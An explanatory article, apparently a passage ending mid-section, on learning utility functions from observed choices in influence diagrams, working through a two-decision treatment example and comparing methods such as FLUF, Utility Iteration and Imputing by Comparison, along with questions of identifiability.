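# Learning utility functions from observed choices, and how precise they must be to predict choices correctly

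## What is known at the start, and what is inferred?

Utility learning infers what someone values from what they choose. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. According to expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory predicts choices from beliefs and utilities, and utility learning works backwards from the choices. Economists, statisticians, operations researchers and computer scientists all have versions of it, under names such as revealed preference, discrete choice, inverse optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning.

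People usually learn utility functions in order to predict choices. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, mention a company that needs to know consumers' preferences before it markets a new product, and a computer game that becomes more challenging by learning its player's strategy. The estimated utilities need not be exact. Someone who likes tea far better than coffee will order tea whether the true difference in utility is large or enormous. If someone is close to indifferent, a tiny error in the estimate is enough to make the prediction wrong. The accuracy needed therefore depends on the decision, and can differ a good deal between two decisions in the same problem. Calculating it requires a model that represents beliefs and preferences separately.

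### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, traces the first use of these diagrams to 1973, when analysts at Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, reprinted in *Decision Analysis* in 2005, is regarded as the founding paper.

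The graph has three types of nodes. A chance node stands for something uncertain and has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents' states (its parents are the nodes with arrows into it). A decision node stands for a choice, and the arrows into it come from whatever the decision maker knows when making that choice. A utility node has a table with a value for each combination of its parents' states. The decisions are made in a fixed order, and the decision maker forgets nothing.

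A diagram may have several utility nodes, in which case their tables are added together. Bielza and colleagues give the textbook example of an oil prospector who decides whether to run a seismic test and then whether to drill. One table depends only on the test, the other depends on drilling and on how much oil there is, and the prospector's utility is the sum. This assumes that a dry well lowers the prospector's utility by the same amount with or without the test. It also leaves fewer values to learn, because two small tables have fewer entries than one big one.

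A strategy specifies which option to choose at each decision node, given the information available there. Solving the diagram means finding the strategy with the highest expected utility. The number of strategies can be prohibitively large, as Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2007) point out in *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits*, so the usual method avoids listing them all and starts from the last decision. For each thing the decision maker might know at that point, it computes the expected utility of every option and keeps the best. It then replaces the decision with a chance node that gives the best option probability 1. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, call this chance node the optimal policy. The method repeats these steps for the preceding decision, and so on until no decisions remain.

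In symbols, averaging over chance (Σ) alternates with maximising over decisions (max), in the order of events. For two decisions D1 and D2, with observations I0 before the first, I1 between them and remaining uncertainties I2:

maximum expected utility = Σ(I0) max(D1) Σ(I1) max(D2) Σ(I2) P · V

Here P is the joint probability of the chance nodes given the decisions, and V is the sum of the utility tables. Hansen and colleagues stress that Σ and max cannot be swapped. Moving a max inside a sum would let the decision maker use information that becomes available only after the decision.

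### The two-decision example

In our two-decision example, a patient picks a first treatment, a1 or a2 (decision A). An early test S then gives result s1 or s2. The probability of s1 is 0.3 after a1 and 0.75 after a2. After seeing the result, the patient picks a second treatment, b1 or b2 (decision B). The outcome O is no recovery (o1), partial recovery (o2) or full recovery (o3). The only utility node has O as its only parent, and it assigns 0 to no recovery, some number u to partial recovery and 1 to full recovery.

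| Test result, second treatment | P(o1) | P(o2) | P(o3) | Expected utility | At u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, b1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2u | 0.52 |
| s1, b2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4u | 0.74 |
| s2, b1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7u | 0.62 |
| s2, b2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1u | 0.66 |

After s2, the patient has to choose between a cautious treatment, b1, which will probably bring a partial recovery, and a riskier one, b2, which brings more full recoveries but also more failures.

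Take u = 0.6 and start with B. After s1, b2 beats b1 by 0.74 to 0.52. After s2, b2 wins again, by 0.66 to 0.62. Reaching s1 is therefore worth 0.74 and reaching s2 is worth 0.66, and A comes down to the chances of each:

- a1: 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.684
- a2: 0.75 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.72

The patient takes a2, then b2 whatever the test result. The expected-utility gap, the difference in expected utility between the best option and a rival, is much larger at B after s1 (0.22) than at B after s2 (0.04) or at A (0.036).

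When choosing B, the patient remembers which first treatment they took, but this doesn't help them choose, because A affects the outcome only through S. The earlier observations and decisions that can change which option is best are usually called the relevant past of a decision, so S is in the relevant past of B and A is not. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) gives another example, in which a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake based on a step count. Adding an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count gives no reason to change the recommendation.

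Because B depends only on S, not on A, the patient has 8 possible strategies instead of 32, so an observer has fewer to consider. A choice of b2 after s1 is also evidence about the same comparison, whichever first treatment preceded it.

### The inverse problem

An outsider who knows all the numbers in a diagram can solve it and predict what the decision maker will do. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) does this with an invented crisis in which Iraq considers buying anthrax to use against American forces, who have a vaccine of uncertain quality. American analysts start out 80% confident that the vaccine works. Then a satellite detects a fire at an old weapons plant, which suggests work on a missile. In the model, the missile would be pointless without anthrax, and buying anthrax makes sense for Iraq only if it has seen that the vaccine fails.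 The fire therefore lowers the analysts' confidence that the vaccine works.

Every link in that chain depends on Iraq's utilities, and Milch and Koller acknowledge that the method treats them as common knowledge. They relax this assumption by adding a node for an unknown preference with a few possible states, such as high or low aversion to dealing with criminal suppliers. Utility learning goes further by treating the entries of the utility tables as unknown.

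Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, worked on this problem with decision trees, which show every possible course of events as a separate branch. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, wrote that computer scientists had developed several methods for learning the probabilities in an influence diagram from data, but had paid little attention to the utilities.

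In Hansen and colleagues' setup, the observer knows the graph and all the probability tables, and assumes that the decision maker believes those same probabilities and maximises expected utility. Only the utility tables are unknown. Following Chajewska and colleagues, they also assume that the decision maker is not using a similar method to learn about the observer, because otherwise the two could end up predicting each other's predictions for ever. These are strong assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations. But the logic of the inference is clearest for a perfect chooser, so that case is a reasonable place to start.

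The data are records of what the decision maker saw and did, up to the last decision. In the two-decision example, one record might be a2, s1, b2. It does not include whether the patient recovered. The patient chose before knowing the outcome, and the observer already knows the probabilities, so learning the outcome would not help the observer infer what the patient wanted.

The observer doesn't see what the patient would have chosen in situations that never arose. A patient who takes a2 gets result s1 three times out of four, so from a single record the observer most likely can't tell what they would have done after s2. Hansen and colleagues call a strategy partially observed when some of its choices are missing in this way.

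### Why utilities need a scale

In the two-decision example, no number of observed choices could determine all three utilities of o1, o2 and o3. Multiplying every utility by a positive number k and adding a constant c changes each option's expected utility in the same way, because the probabilities of the outcomes sum to 1, so the options keep the same ranking. For example, the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 lead to the same choices as 1, 3.4 and 5.

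The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where this freedom comes from, using three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The person's preferences determine Bangkok's relative position, but the numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff are a convention.

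The experimenter with the lottery controls the odds, but the observer of a diagram can use only the choices that happen to occur. Unless the chooser is indifferent, a choice shows only whether the utility is above or below some value.

The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes' utilities matter as well as their ranking. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet is worth 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. When both sets are rescaled so that getting wet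 is worth 0 and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 1, they differ only in the value of the middle outcome, which is 0.5 in the first set and about 0.33 in the second.

Normalising utilities means doing just that, giving two chosen outcomes the values 0 and 1. For the patient, with U as the utility function on any scale one likes,

u = (U(o2) − U(o1)) / (U(o3) − U(o1))

and this ratio comes out the same whatever k and c are. Three unknowns have become one. The step uses a piece of prior knowledge, that the patient prefers full recovery to none; with the order wrong, the scale would be upside down. It does not force u to lie between 0 and 1. A patient for whom partial recovery was worse than no recovery would have a negative u, odd as that would be.

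The precision of a utility estimate is meaningful only if the scale is fixed. An error of 0.05 is much larger relative to a scale from 0 to 1 than to one from 0 to 100. Hansen and colleagues require all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't fully fix the scale, because halving every utility still satisfies the rule. Bhattacharjya and Shachter fix it by assigning 1 to an outcome at least as good as any that can happen, and 0 to one at least as bad. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability of getting the better of these two in a lottery between them, set so that the person is indifferent between the lottery and that outcome.

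In diagrams with several utility nodes, a constant can also be moved from one utility table to another without affecting choices. Adding 5 to every entry in the oil prospector's test table and subtracting 5 from every entry in the drilling table leaves every sum unchanged, so choices can never determine the individual entries in each table. The tables must share a common scale, however, because doubling the test table alone would double the cost of the test relative to the oil and could change the decision to run it.

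Normalised utilities also can't be used to compare how much two people care about an outcome. Two patients who both have u = 0.6 make the same trade-offs between recoveries, but one may care far more than the other about recovering at all.

### Three meanings of a correct prediction

Suppose the patient's true u is 0.6 and an observer has estimated it with some error. Whether the observer predicts the patient's choice correctly depends on which options the patient is choosing between.

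The simplest standard is whether the observer correctly predicts which option the patient will choose. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the size of the estimated difference in utility between the options doesn't matter as long as its sign is right.

But people do not always choose the same way twice, and then the natural goal is to predict the probability of each choice. A company planning its stock wants to know what share of customers will buy, not just what the typical customer prefers. Everitt and colleagues define a policy in this form, as a probability for each option given what the decision maker knows. A common model is the logit rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(α × expected utility). The parameter α, the choice sensitivity, measures how strongly choices respond to differences in expected utility. The probabilities depend on the size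 of these differences, whether they are large or small, so every error in u shifts the prediction at least a little.

The remaining standard is low regret. Regret is the expected utility, measured by the true utilities, that the decision maker loses by taking an option other than the best one. Hansen and colleagues judge their methods similarly, by comparing the expected utility of the strategy they predict with that of the strategy the decision maker actually uses. Under this standard, a wrong prediction between two nearly equal options is a small error. That suits an assistant acting on the patient's behalf better than it suits a rival who needs to know the next move.

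Two wrong estimates of u show how far these standards can diverge. The probabilities in the table assume α = 10.

| Estimate of u | Predicted strategy | Predicted probability of b2 after s2 | Regret of the predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | a2, then b2 after either result | 60% | 0 |
| 0.4 | a2, then b2 after either result | 83% | 0 |
| 0.7 | a2, then b2 after s1 but b1 after s2 | 45% | 0.01 |

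The estimate of 0.4 has twice the error of the estimate of 0.7, but it leads to the right option every time. It is worse at predicting how often patients of this kind will gamble after s2. The estimate of 0.7 leads to the wrong treatment after s2, but a patient who followed it would lose only 0.04 there and would reach s2 only a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01.

Operations researchers make a related distinction in inverse optimisation, which tries to recover the objective behind decisions that someone has presumably optimised. A predictability loss measures the distance from the observed decision to the nearest decision that is optimal under the estimated objective. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) proposed an alternative, the suboptimality loss, which measures how much less value the observed decision achieves than an optimal one. *Inverse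 Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) uses both losses and extends them to problems where the constraints are also unknown.

Suboptimality loss is similar to regret, but it measures the actual choice using the estimated utilities, whereas regret measures the predicted choice using the true ones. With an estimate of 0.7, the patient's actual choice of b2 after s2 has a suboptimality loss of 0.02, while the predicted choice of b1 has a regret of 0.04. The observer can calculate the suboptimality loss from the data, but not the regret, because that requires knowing the true u.

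## How do observed choices narrow down the possible utilities?

If a rational person picks one option over another, the chosen option has at least as high an expected utility as the rejected one. An observer who knows the probabilities can write this as an inequality in the unknown utilities. Let v1, v2 and v3 be the patient's utilities for no recovery, partial recovery and full recovery. If the patient takes b2 after s1, then

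0.1v1 + 0.4v2 + 0.5v3 ≥ 0.4v1 + 0.2v2 + 0.4v3

which simplifies to −0.3v1 + 0.2v2 + 0.1v3 ≥ 0. On the normalised scale, where v1 = 0, v2 = u and v3 = 1, this means u ≥ −0.5. The observer has learned almost nothing, because b2 after s1 makes both kinds of recovery more likely and nearly every patient would take it. Taking b2 after s2 is more informative. It means that 0.6 + 0.1u ≥ 0.2 + 0.7u, so u is at most 2/3.

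A decision with m options gives m − 1 inequalities of this kind, one for each rejected option. They are linear because expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by known probabilities. Each inequality divides the space of utility functions along a flat boundary and rules out one side. The functions that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set.

### The function that explains everything

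Observed choices can never rule out a utility function that gives all three of the patient's outcomes the same value. Under this function, every option has the same expected utility, so every choice is optimal. It is usually called the trivial utility function, and it is useless for prediction because it permits every choice.

Hansen and colleagues exclude it by using strict inequalities, which require the chosen option to be better than its rivals, not just as good. This also excludes a patient who is exactly indifferent and picks b2 anyway, but exact indifference is rare enough to ignore. Normalising has the same effect in the two-decision example, since o1 and o3 can't be equal if one is worth 0 and the other 1.

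The trivial utility function, in which every table is flat, is always at the edge of the feasible set. In the inequality for b2 after s1, the coefficients −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 sum to zero because the probabilities on each side sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues prove that the coefficients for each utility table sum to zero in every inequality derived from a complete strategy. The trivial function therefore lies on the boundary of every cut. If someone's choices contradict each other, flat tables may be the only ones that satisfy the weak inequalities, and no tables satisfy the strict ones.

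### When the whole strategy is visible

The observer writes down the inequalities for the last decision first, then works backwards. Solving a diagram follows the same order, but here each later decision is fixed at the observed choice.

Two records, a2, s1, b2 and a2, s2, b2, reveal the patient's whole strategy, because the best second treatment depends only on the test result. With b2 fixed after both results, a2 leads to the three outcomes with probabilities 0.15, 0.325 and 0.525, and a1 with probabilities 0.24, 0.19 and 0.57. Choosing a2 therefore implies

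−0.09v1 + 0.135v2 − 0.045v3 > 0

or u > 1/3. Together with the limit of 2/3 from the choice after s2, this puts u between 1/3 and 2/3.

More records of the same choices from this patient will not narrow the interval, because a perfect chooser with u = 0.6 chooses the same way every time and each repetition gives the same inequalities. If someone's choice probabilities depend on the size of the utility differences, the observer can learn more from how often they choose each option.

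### When some choices are unseen

The patient's choice of a2 depended on what they would do after s2, but the single record a2, s1, b2 doesn't show this. The observer can only assume the patient would have taken the better option after s2, so the inequality contains a maximum.

In this example the inequality is still easy to solve. Choosing a2 instead of a1 raises the chance of s1 from 0.3 to 0.75, so the patient must prefer reaching s1 to reaching s2:

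0.5 + 0.4u > max(0.2 + 0.7u, 0.6 + 0.1u)

The left side must exceed both terms on the right. Exceeding b1 requires u < 1, and exceeding b2 requires u > 1/3, so the exact feasible set for this record is 1/3 < u < 1.

The record also confirms the scale's assumption that full recovery is better than none. The comparison with b1 shows that v3 > v2, and the choice of b2 after s1 shows that 0.2v2 + 0.1v3 > 0.3v1. Together these inequalities imply v3 > v1.

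A patient who took a1 instead would be harder to analyse. With the record a1, s1, b2, the inequality reverses, so the maximum must exceed 0.5 + 0.4u. Only one of the two terms in the maximum needs to be large enough, so u can be either below 1/3 or above 1. Values of 0.2 and 1.2 both fit the record, but their average, 0.7, does not. Linear programming, the standard tool for handling linear inequalities, can't search a feasible set with a gap like this in a single run.

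The exact solution is to consider every possible policy for the unseen situations. For each policy, we find the set of utilities that would make it optimal and apply the linear inequalities within that set. We then combine the resulting sets. Hansen and colleagues describe this method but did not implement it. In their main test problem, the last decision has three options and can arise in up to 448 situations, which in principle allows up to 3^448 policies.

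### Bounding each coefficient separately

Chajewska and colleagues avoided the maximum by accepting a larger feasible set. Their method resolves all uncertainty about later choices in favor of the chosen option. It weights each outcome's utility separately, using the largest probability that any unseen later choice could give that outcome for the chosen option, and the smallest for the rejected one. The resulting constraint is again linear in the utilities.

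Their method works on decision trees. In 2004 the Aalborg group adapted it to influence diagrams as FLUF ("FLUF Learning Utility Function"). Both versions produce the same feasible set, but a decision tree can be far larger than an influence diagram for the same problem.

For the record a2, s1, b2, the unseen choice is the one after s2. The largest probability of o1 there is 0.3, under b2. For o2 it is 0.7, under b1, and for o3 it is 0.6, under b2 again. These probabilities sum to 1.6, since no single treatment could produce all three. The smallest ones are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.4. Combining them with the observed choice after s1 gives

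- an upper bound for a2: 0.15v1 + 0.475v2 + 0.525v3
- a lower bound for a1: 0.1v1 + 0.19v2 + 0.29v3

The relaxed inequality requires the upper bound to exceed the lower one:

0.05v1 + 0.285v2 + 0.235v3 > 0

FLUF has to keep all utilities between 0 and 1, because multiplying a negative utility by a larger probability would lower it rather than raise it. In that range, this inequality always holds unless all three utilities are zero, so the patient's choice of a2, which narrowed the exact set to between 1/3 and 1, now has no effect.

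Hansen and colleagues work through the same record but make two errors and print a different inequality, −0.07v1 + 0.315v2 + 0.205v3 > 0. They bound a1 using the probabilities for b1 after s1, although the patient took b2 there, and they omit a factor of 0.7 in the last step. The errors don't affect their conclusions, because the printed inequality, though it looks more informative, already follows from the choice of b2 over b1 and so also rules out no additional utilities.

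The relaxation always keeps the true utility function, but it also keeps many false ones. Hansen and colleagues give the example (0, 1, 0), which describes a patient who values partial recovery and considers full recovery as bad as none. This function is in the relaxed set, but such a patient would get an expected utility of 0.61 from a1 and only 0.475 from a2, so they would never have produced the record.

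### Picking one function from the set

When utility functions in the feasible set predict different choices, the observer needs either to pick one function or to weigh the candidates. FLUF picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the set. Linear programming can find this centre by maximising the sphere's radius. FLUF uses the centre because the false functions let in by the relaxation probably lie near the set's boundaries, so the safest estimate is as far from the boundaries as possible.

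For the record a2, s1, b2, the centre is at about (0.31, 0.69, 0.69). This gives u = 1, which means the patient likes partial recovery as much as full recovery. Under this estimate a1 and a2 are tied, so FLUF can't reliably predict the choice of a2, even though that choice is in the record.

Hansen and colleagues ran FLUF 30 times on 200 simulated records. After each new record, they checked how many of the records so far it could reproduce, counting a record only if both decisions were right. On average it reproduced about 80%, and this figure stopped changing after 20 records. Any function in the exact feasible set would have reproduced all of them, so the relaxation caused the failures on the other 20%.

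Another weakness of the sphere, which would remain even with the exact set, is that its centre depends on how the observer writes down the utilities. In the space of v1, v2 and v3, the centre of the exact set corresponds to u = 0.65. On the normalised scale, the centre of the interval from 1/3 to 1 is 2/3. The difference is tiny, but at 0.65 the patient takes b2 after s2, while at 2/3 they are indifferent.

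Chajewska and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions before any choices are observed. They then look for a function in the feasible set that is likely under the prior. *Learning Influence Diagram Utility Function* (Lei, 2020) takes a similar approach for influence diagrams, conditioning a prior on the constraints from past decisions.

If the decision maker never errs, conditioning on the exact set removes the functions outside it and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Any prediction that the observed choices don't settle therefore depends on the prior. Suppose an observer thinks all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After the record a2, s1, b2, the probability that the patient would take b2 after s2 is 50%, since half of the remaining interval lies below 2/3. If the prior is instead a normal distribution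 with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability is about 95%. With a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, it is about 9%.

A prior this influential should come from data. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, estimate one from a database of other people's utilities. They apply this to prenatal testing, where each outcome combines the test used, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. That makes 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplifying and dropping the very unlikely ones. Interviewers can ask about only about 10 outcomes an hour, and people's answers become less consistent as they tire.

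The model divides the population into a few types of people with similar preferences. Within each type, utilities are sums of smaller functions, each involving a few features of the outcome, and the parameters of these functions follow a normal distribution. The learning algorithm uses the database to estimate who belongs to which type and how each type's utilities break down into smaller functions, even if some answers are missing.

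For a new person, the most probable utility function is a compromise between their own answers and the average for their type. The estimate is closer to the average when the answers are noisier or people of that type are more alike. Chajewska and Koller report that this gives robust estimates with significantly fewer questions. Their data are answers to direct questions about utilities, not observed choices, but the resulting distribution is the kind of prior that choice-based methods need. The distribution will give poor predictions for someone unlike anyone in the database.

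### Filling in the unseen choices

The 2005 Aalborg study tried to remove the relaxation by guessing the unseen choices. Once every situation has a choice, observed or guessed, the strategy counts as fully observed and the ordinary inequalities apply. The guessed choices only fill the gaps in calculations about earlier decisions and don't produce inequalities of their own.

Hansen and colleagues developed two ways to guess what a person would choose in unseen situations. Utility Iteration takes the centre of the current feasible set as a provisional utility function, uses it to predict these choices, and updates the function after each observed decision it processes. Imputing by Comparison picks the option whose outcome probabilities are closest to those of a choice the person actually made.

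For the record a2, s1, b2, the two methods fill in different choices after s2. Utility Iteration starts from the centre at (0.31, 0.69, 0.69), where b1 after s2 has an expected utility of 0.65 and b2 has 0.58, so it fills in b1. Imputing by Comparison picks the option whose outcome probabilities are closest to those of the observed choice, which were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. After s2, the sum of squared differences from these is 0.18 for b1 and 0.14 for b2, so it fills in b2. The patient with u = 0.6 would have taken b2.

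Completing the calculation for each method, with the sphere's centre as the final estimate, gives a surprising result:

| Method | What the choice of a2 adds | Estimate of u | Predicted strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | u is between 1/3 and 1 | 0.65 | a2, then b2 after either result |
| FLUF | Nothing | 1 | a1 and a2 tied, then b2 after s1 but b1 after s2 |
| Utility Iteration | u is below 1 | 0.35 | a2, then b2 after either result |
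| Imputing by Comparison | u is above 1/3 | 2 | a1, then b2 after s1 but b1 after s2 |

Utility Iteration fills in the missing choice incorrectly but still predicts the whole strategy correctly, while Imputing by Comparison fills it in correctly but mispredicts two of the three choices, including the recorded a2. Each filled-in choice gives one of the two limits on u. The upper limit happens to be more useful for this patient, but with a single record that is mostly luck.

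A wrong guess can also exclude the true utility, which the relaxation never does. Suppose a patient with u = 0.2 produces the record a1, s1, b2. Utility Iteration starts from the same centre and again fills in b1 after s2. It then infers from the choice of a1 that u is above 1, which would mean that the patient prefers partial recovery to full recovery. With FLUF, the choice of a1 would not narrow the set of possible utilities, but the set would still contain 0.2. More records would soon help, because a1 leads to s2 seven times out of ten, and the observer would then see what the patient actually chooses there.

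Wrong guesses can even make a consistent person seem to contradict themselves, leaving the feasible set empty. Trying every combination of guesses would fix this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so the Aalborg methods delete a record instead. Imputing by Comparison also ignores the options that the person turned down, a weakness that Hansen and colleagues acknowledge. The worst option in a situation where every option is good may closely resemble the best option in another situation.

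### What the experiments found

Hansen and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated decision makers whose true utilities they knew. The main test problem had an early decision with four options, a late decision with three, and 25 unknown utilities. Nearly every test had ten runs of 200 records, and the methods used at most the latest 100. The percentages below weight each situation by how likely it is to arise.

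With fixed utilities, all three methods correctly predicted the late decision about 98% of the time after 39 to 53 records. On the early decision, FLUF reached about 80% after two records and stayed near that level, while Utility Iteration was right at least 97% of the time after 35 records and Imputing by Comparison did about as well. This fits the inequalities, since the last decision has no later choices to guess or relax.

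The gap almost disappears when measured by expected utility. The strategy that FLUF predicted achieved 0.98, against 0.99 for the other two. FLUF often made mistakes on the early decision, but they lowered expected utility only slightly.

To find out why early decisions were harder to predict, Hansen and colleagues added another decision with three options, further from the utility nodes. FLUF predicted it correctly only 40% to 80% of the time, and Utility Iteration about 95%. They attribute the difficulty to the greater number of chance events between an early decision and its consequences. Ranking the outcomes correctly is often enough to predict a late decision. An early decision depends on averages over many outcomes, so the relative sizes of the utilities matter too.

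#### Changing utilities

The study also let utilities change over time. Hansen and colleagues argue that apparent changes in taste often come from something missing in the model, such as how well a bus driver slept. Either way, old records may contradict new ones. When they did, the methods deleted the oldest records until the feasible set was no longer empty.

In the drift tests, each utility changed by up to 0.01 between records, and the methods kept only about 10 records on average. When utilities drifted steadily in one direction or wandered without limits, the two guessing methods predicted the early decision correctly about 80% of the time, and FLUF about 60%. All three predicted the late decision correctly about 60% of the time. When utilities stayed within 20% of their starting values, every method predicted each decision correctly around 70% of the time. Weakening old inequalities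 gradually instead of deleting them made no significant difference.

A sudden change was easier to handle than a slow one. In one test the utilities jumped after 100 records, and accuracy on the late decision fell to 20% but was back at 98% about 30 records later. FLUF's accuracy on the early decision rose from 80% to 99%, but only because the new utilities made the same option best in every situation. Jumps every ten records were much harder to handle, and FLUF's expected utility fell to 0.64 after the first jump before recovering.

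#### Noisy records

In the noise test, each record had a 5% chance of being corrupted by setting three randomly chosen nodes to random states. Deleting the oldest records makes little sense in this case, because the newest may be the faulty one. The guessing methods instead searched for a single record whose removal would resolve the contradiction, starting with the oldest. After a set number of contradictions, they tried the newest record first.

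With the special treatment, both guessing methods reached an expected utility of 0.99 after about 40 records. Their predictions were almost as accurate as without noise, but they needed about 20 more records to get there. Without the treatment, Utility Iteration fluctuated between 0.97 and 0.99. The test covered only one problem and one rate of corruption, and the errors were random. Nielsen and Jensen's work on inconsistent behaviour deals with mistakes by the decision maker.

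#### Larger problems

The last test had four decisions and 121 utilities, which drifted within 20% of their starting values. On a 2005 laptop, FLUF had not finished processing the first record after 30 minutes. Utility Iteration took about 16 hours per run of 200 records, and Imputing by Comparison took about 60 hours for the only run it completed.

Utility Iteration predicted two of the decisions correctly about 50% of the time and the other two about 70%. Random guessing would have been correct 20% to 33% of the time, as the decisions had three to five options. The expected utility of its predicted strategy was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for the same kind of drift in the smaller problem.

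## When do choices determine the utility function?

The observer needs a different kind of data to narrow the patient's u beyond the range from 1/3 to 2/3. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, up to a stated transformation such as a change of scale. It is partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of possible values.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) defines this more formally. Two explanations of someone's behaviour are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities in every situation. The data identify a model if no two different explanations are observationally equivalent. For a perfect chooser, every probability is 0 or 1, so u = 0.4 and u = 0.6 are observationally equivalent in the two-decision example, while u = 0.7 predicts a different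 choice after s2.

### Why perfect choosers leave a range

A patient who never errs changes strategy only when u crosses certain thresholds. Between 0 and 1 there are two of them, so all such patients behave in one of three ways:

| Value of u | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | a1, then b2 after either result |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | a2, then b2 after either result |
| 2/3 to 1 | a2, then b2 after s1 but b1 after s2 |

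An observer who could watch the patient in every possible situation would learn only which row applies. Other menus (sets of options) would add other thresholds, but a finite number of menus has a finite number of thresholds, always with gaps between them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, find the same thing when the unknown is a person's attitude to risk. They assume the observer knows the reward for each action but not how much the person values each possible total reward. In their example, the person chooses between two actions, and a range of values for totals of 1 and 1.5 makes the observed choice optimal, even when the scale of the utility function is fixed.

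The standard gamble lets the experimenter narrow the range for u as far as they like. The patient chooses between a guaranteed partial recovery and a gamble that brings full recovery with probability p and no recovery otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is p, so the patient takes it whenever p is greater than u. Suppose the experimenter already knows that u is between 1/3 and 2/3 and always sets p in the middle of the remaining range. A patient with u = 0.6 refuses the gamble at p = 0.5 and p = 0.583, then accepts it at p = 0.625. These three answers narrow the range to between 0.583 and 0.625, and each further answer halves it.

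No finite series of these choices narrows u to a single value. A continuum of gambles, one for every p, would, because the patient switches from refusing to accepting exactly at p = u. The experimenter could also ask the patient directly which p would make them indifferent, as with the holiday lottery. An exact answer gives an equation instead of an inequality and so determines u at once, but the patient has to name a number rather than just pick an option.

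### What choices never reveal

Even choices over a continuum of gambles leave the utility function's scale and additive constant undetermined, and larger diagrams leave more undetermined. Utilities affect choices only through differences in expected utility between options available in the same situation. A change to the tables that adds the same amount to the expected utility of every one of those options therefore has no effect on choices and can't be inferred from them.

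Constants can move between the oil prospector's two tables, but much more can move when two utility nodes have the same parents. Suppose the patient's diagram had one node for physical health and another for peace of mind, both with O as their only parent. The tables (0, 0.2, 0.5) and (0, 0.4, 0.5) would produce the same choices as (0, 0.5, 0.9) and (0, 0.1, 0.1), because both pairs add up to (0, 0.6, 1). Choices can therefore identify the sum, but not how it is split between the two nodes. If the nodes share only some of their parents, any function of the shared parents can move from one table to the other.

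Choices also don't reveal the utility of an outcome whose probability no decision affects. Suppose every treatment carried the same 5% risk of an allergic reaction, whatever the test result. The reaction's utility would add the same amount to every option's expected utility, so it would cancel out of every comparison. The patient would choose the same treatments whether they considered the reaction a nuisance or worse than death. The same is true of outcomes that can't happen under any option.

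Some of this freedom is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, which is whether all the utility functions that fit the data equally well give the same answer for the purpose at hand. To predict the patient's choice between the existing treatments, we don't need to know the split between health and peace of mind, or the utility of the allergic reaction. But if a new treatment doubles the risk of a reaction, the prediction depends on the reaction's utility, and the old choices contain no information about it.

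### Anonymous answers from two people

Answers to questions about indifference can identify more than one person's utilities at a time. In *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) consider two people who both answer every question, when the questioner can't tell whose answer is whose. In their example, one car costs €30,000 and can travel 200 km before it needs refuelling or recharging, and each person is asked what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive. The questioner receives two answers, €34,000 and €43,000.

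Each person's value function adds up one part for each criterion, such as price or range. Each part is made of straight segments, and the questioner knows where they begin and end but not their slopes. A question that stays within one segment of each criterion gives the ratio of two slopes for each person. But each pair of answers can be matched to the two people in two ways, so ten questions asked carelessly could leave 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations.

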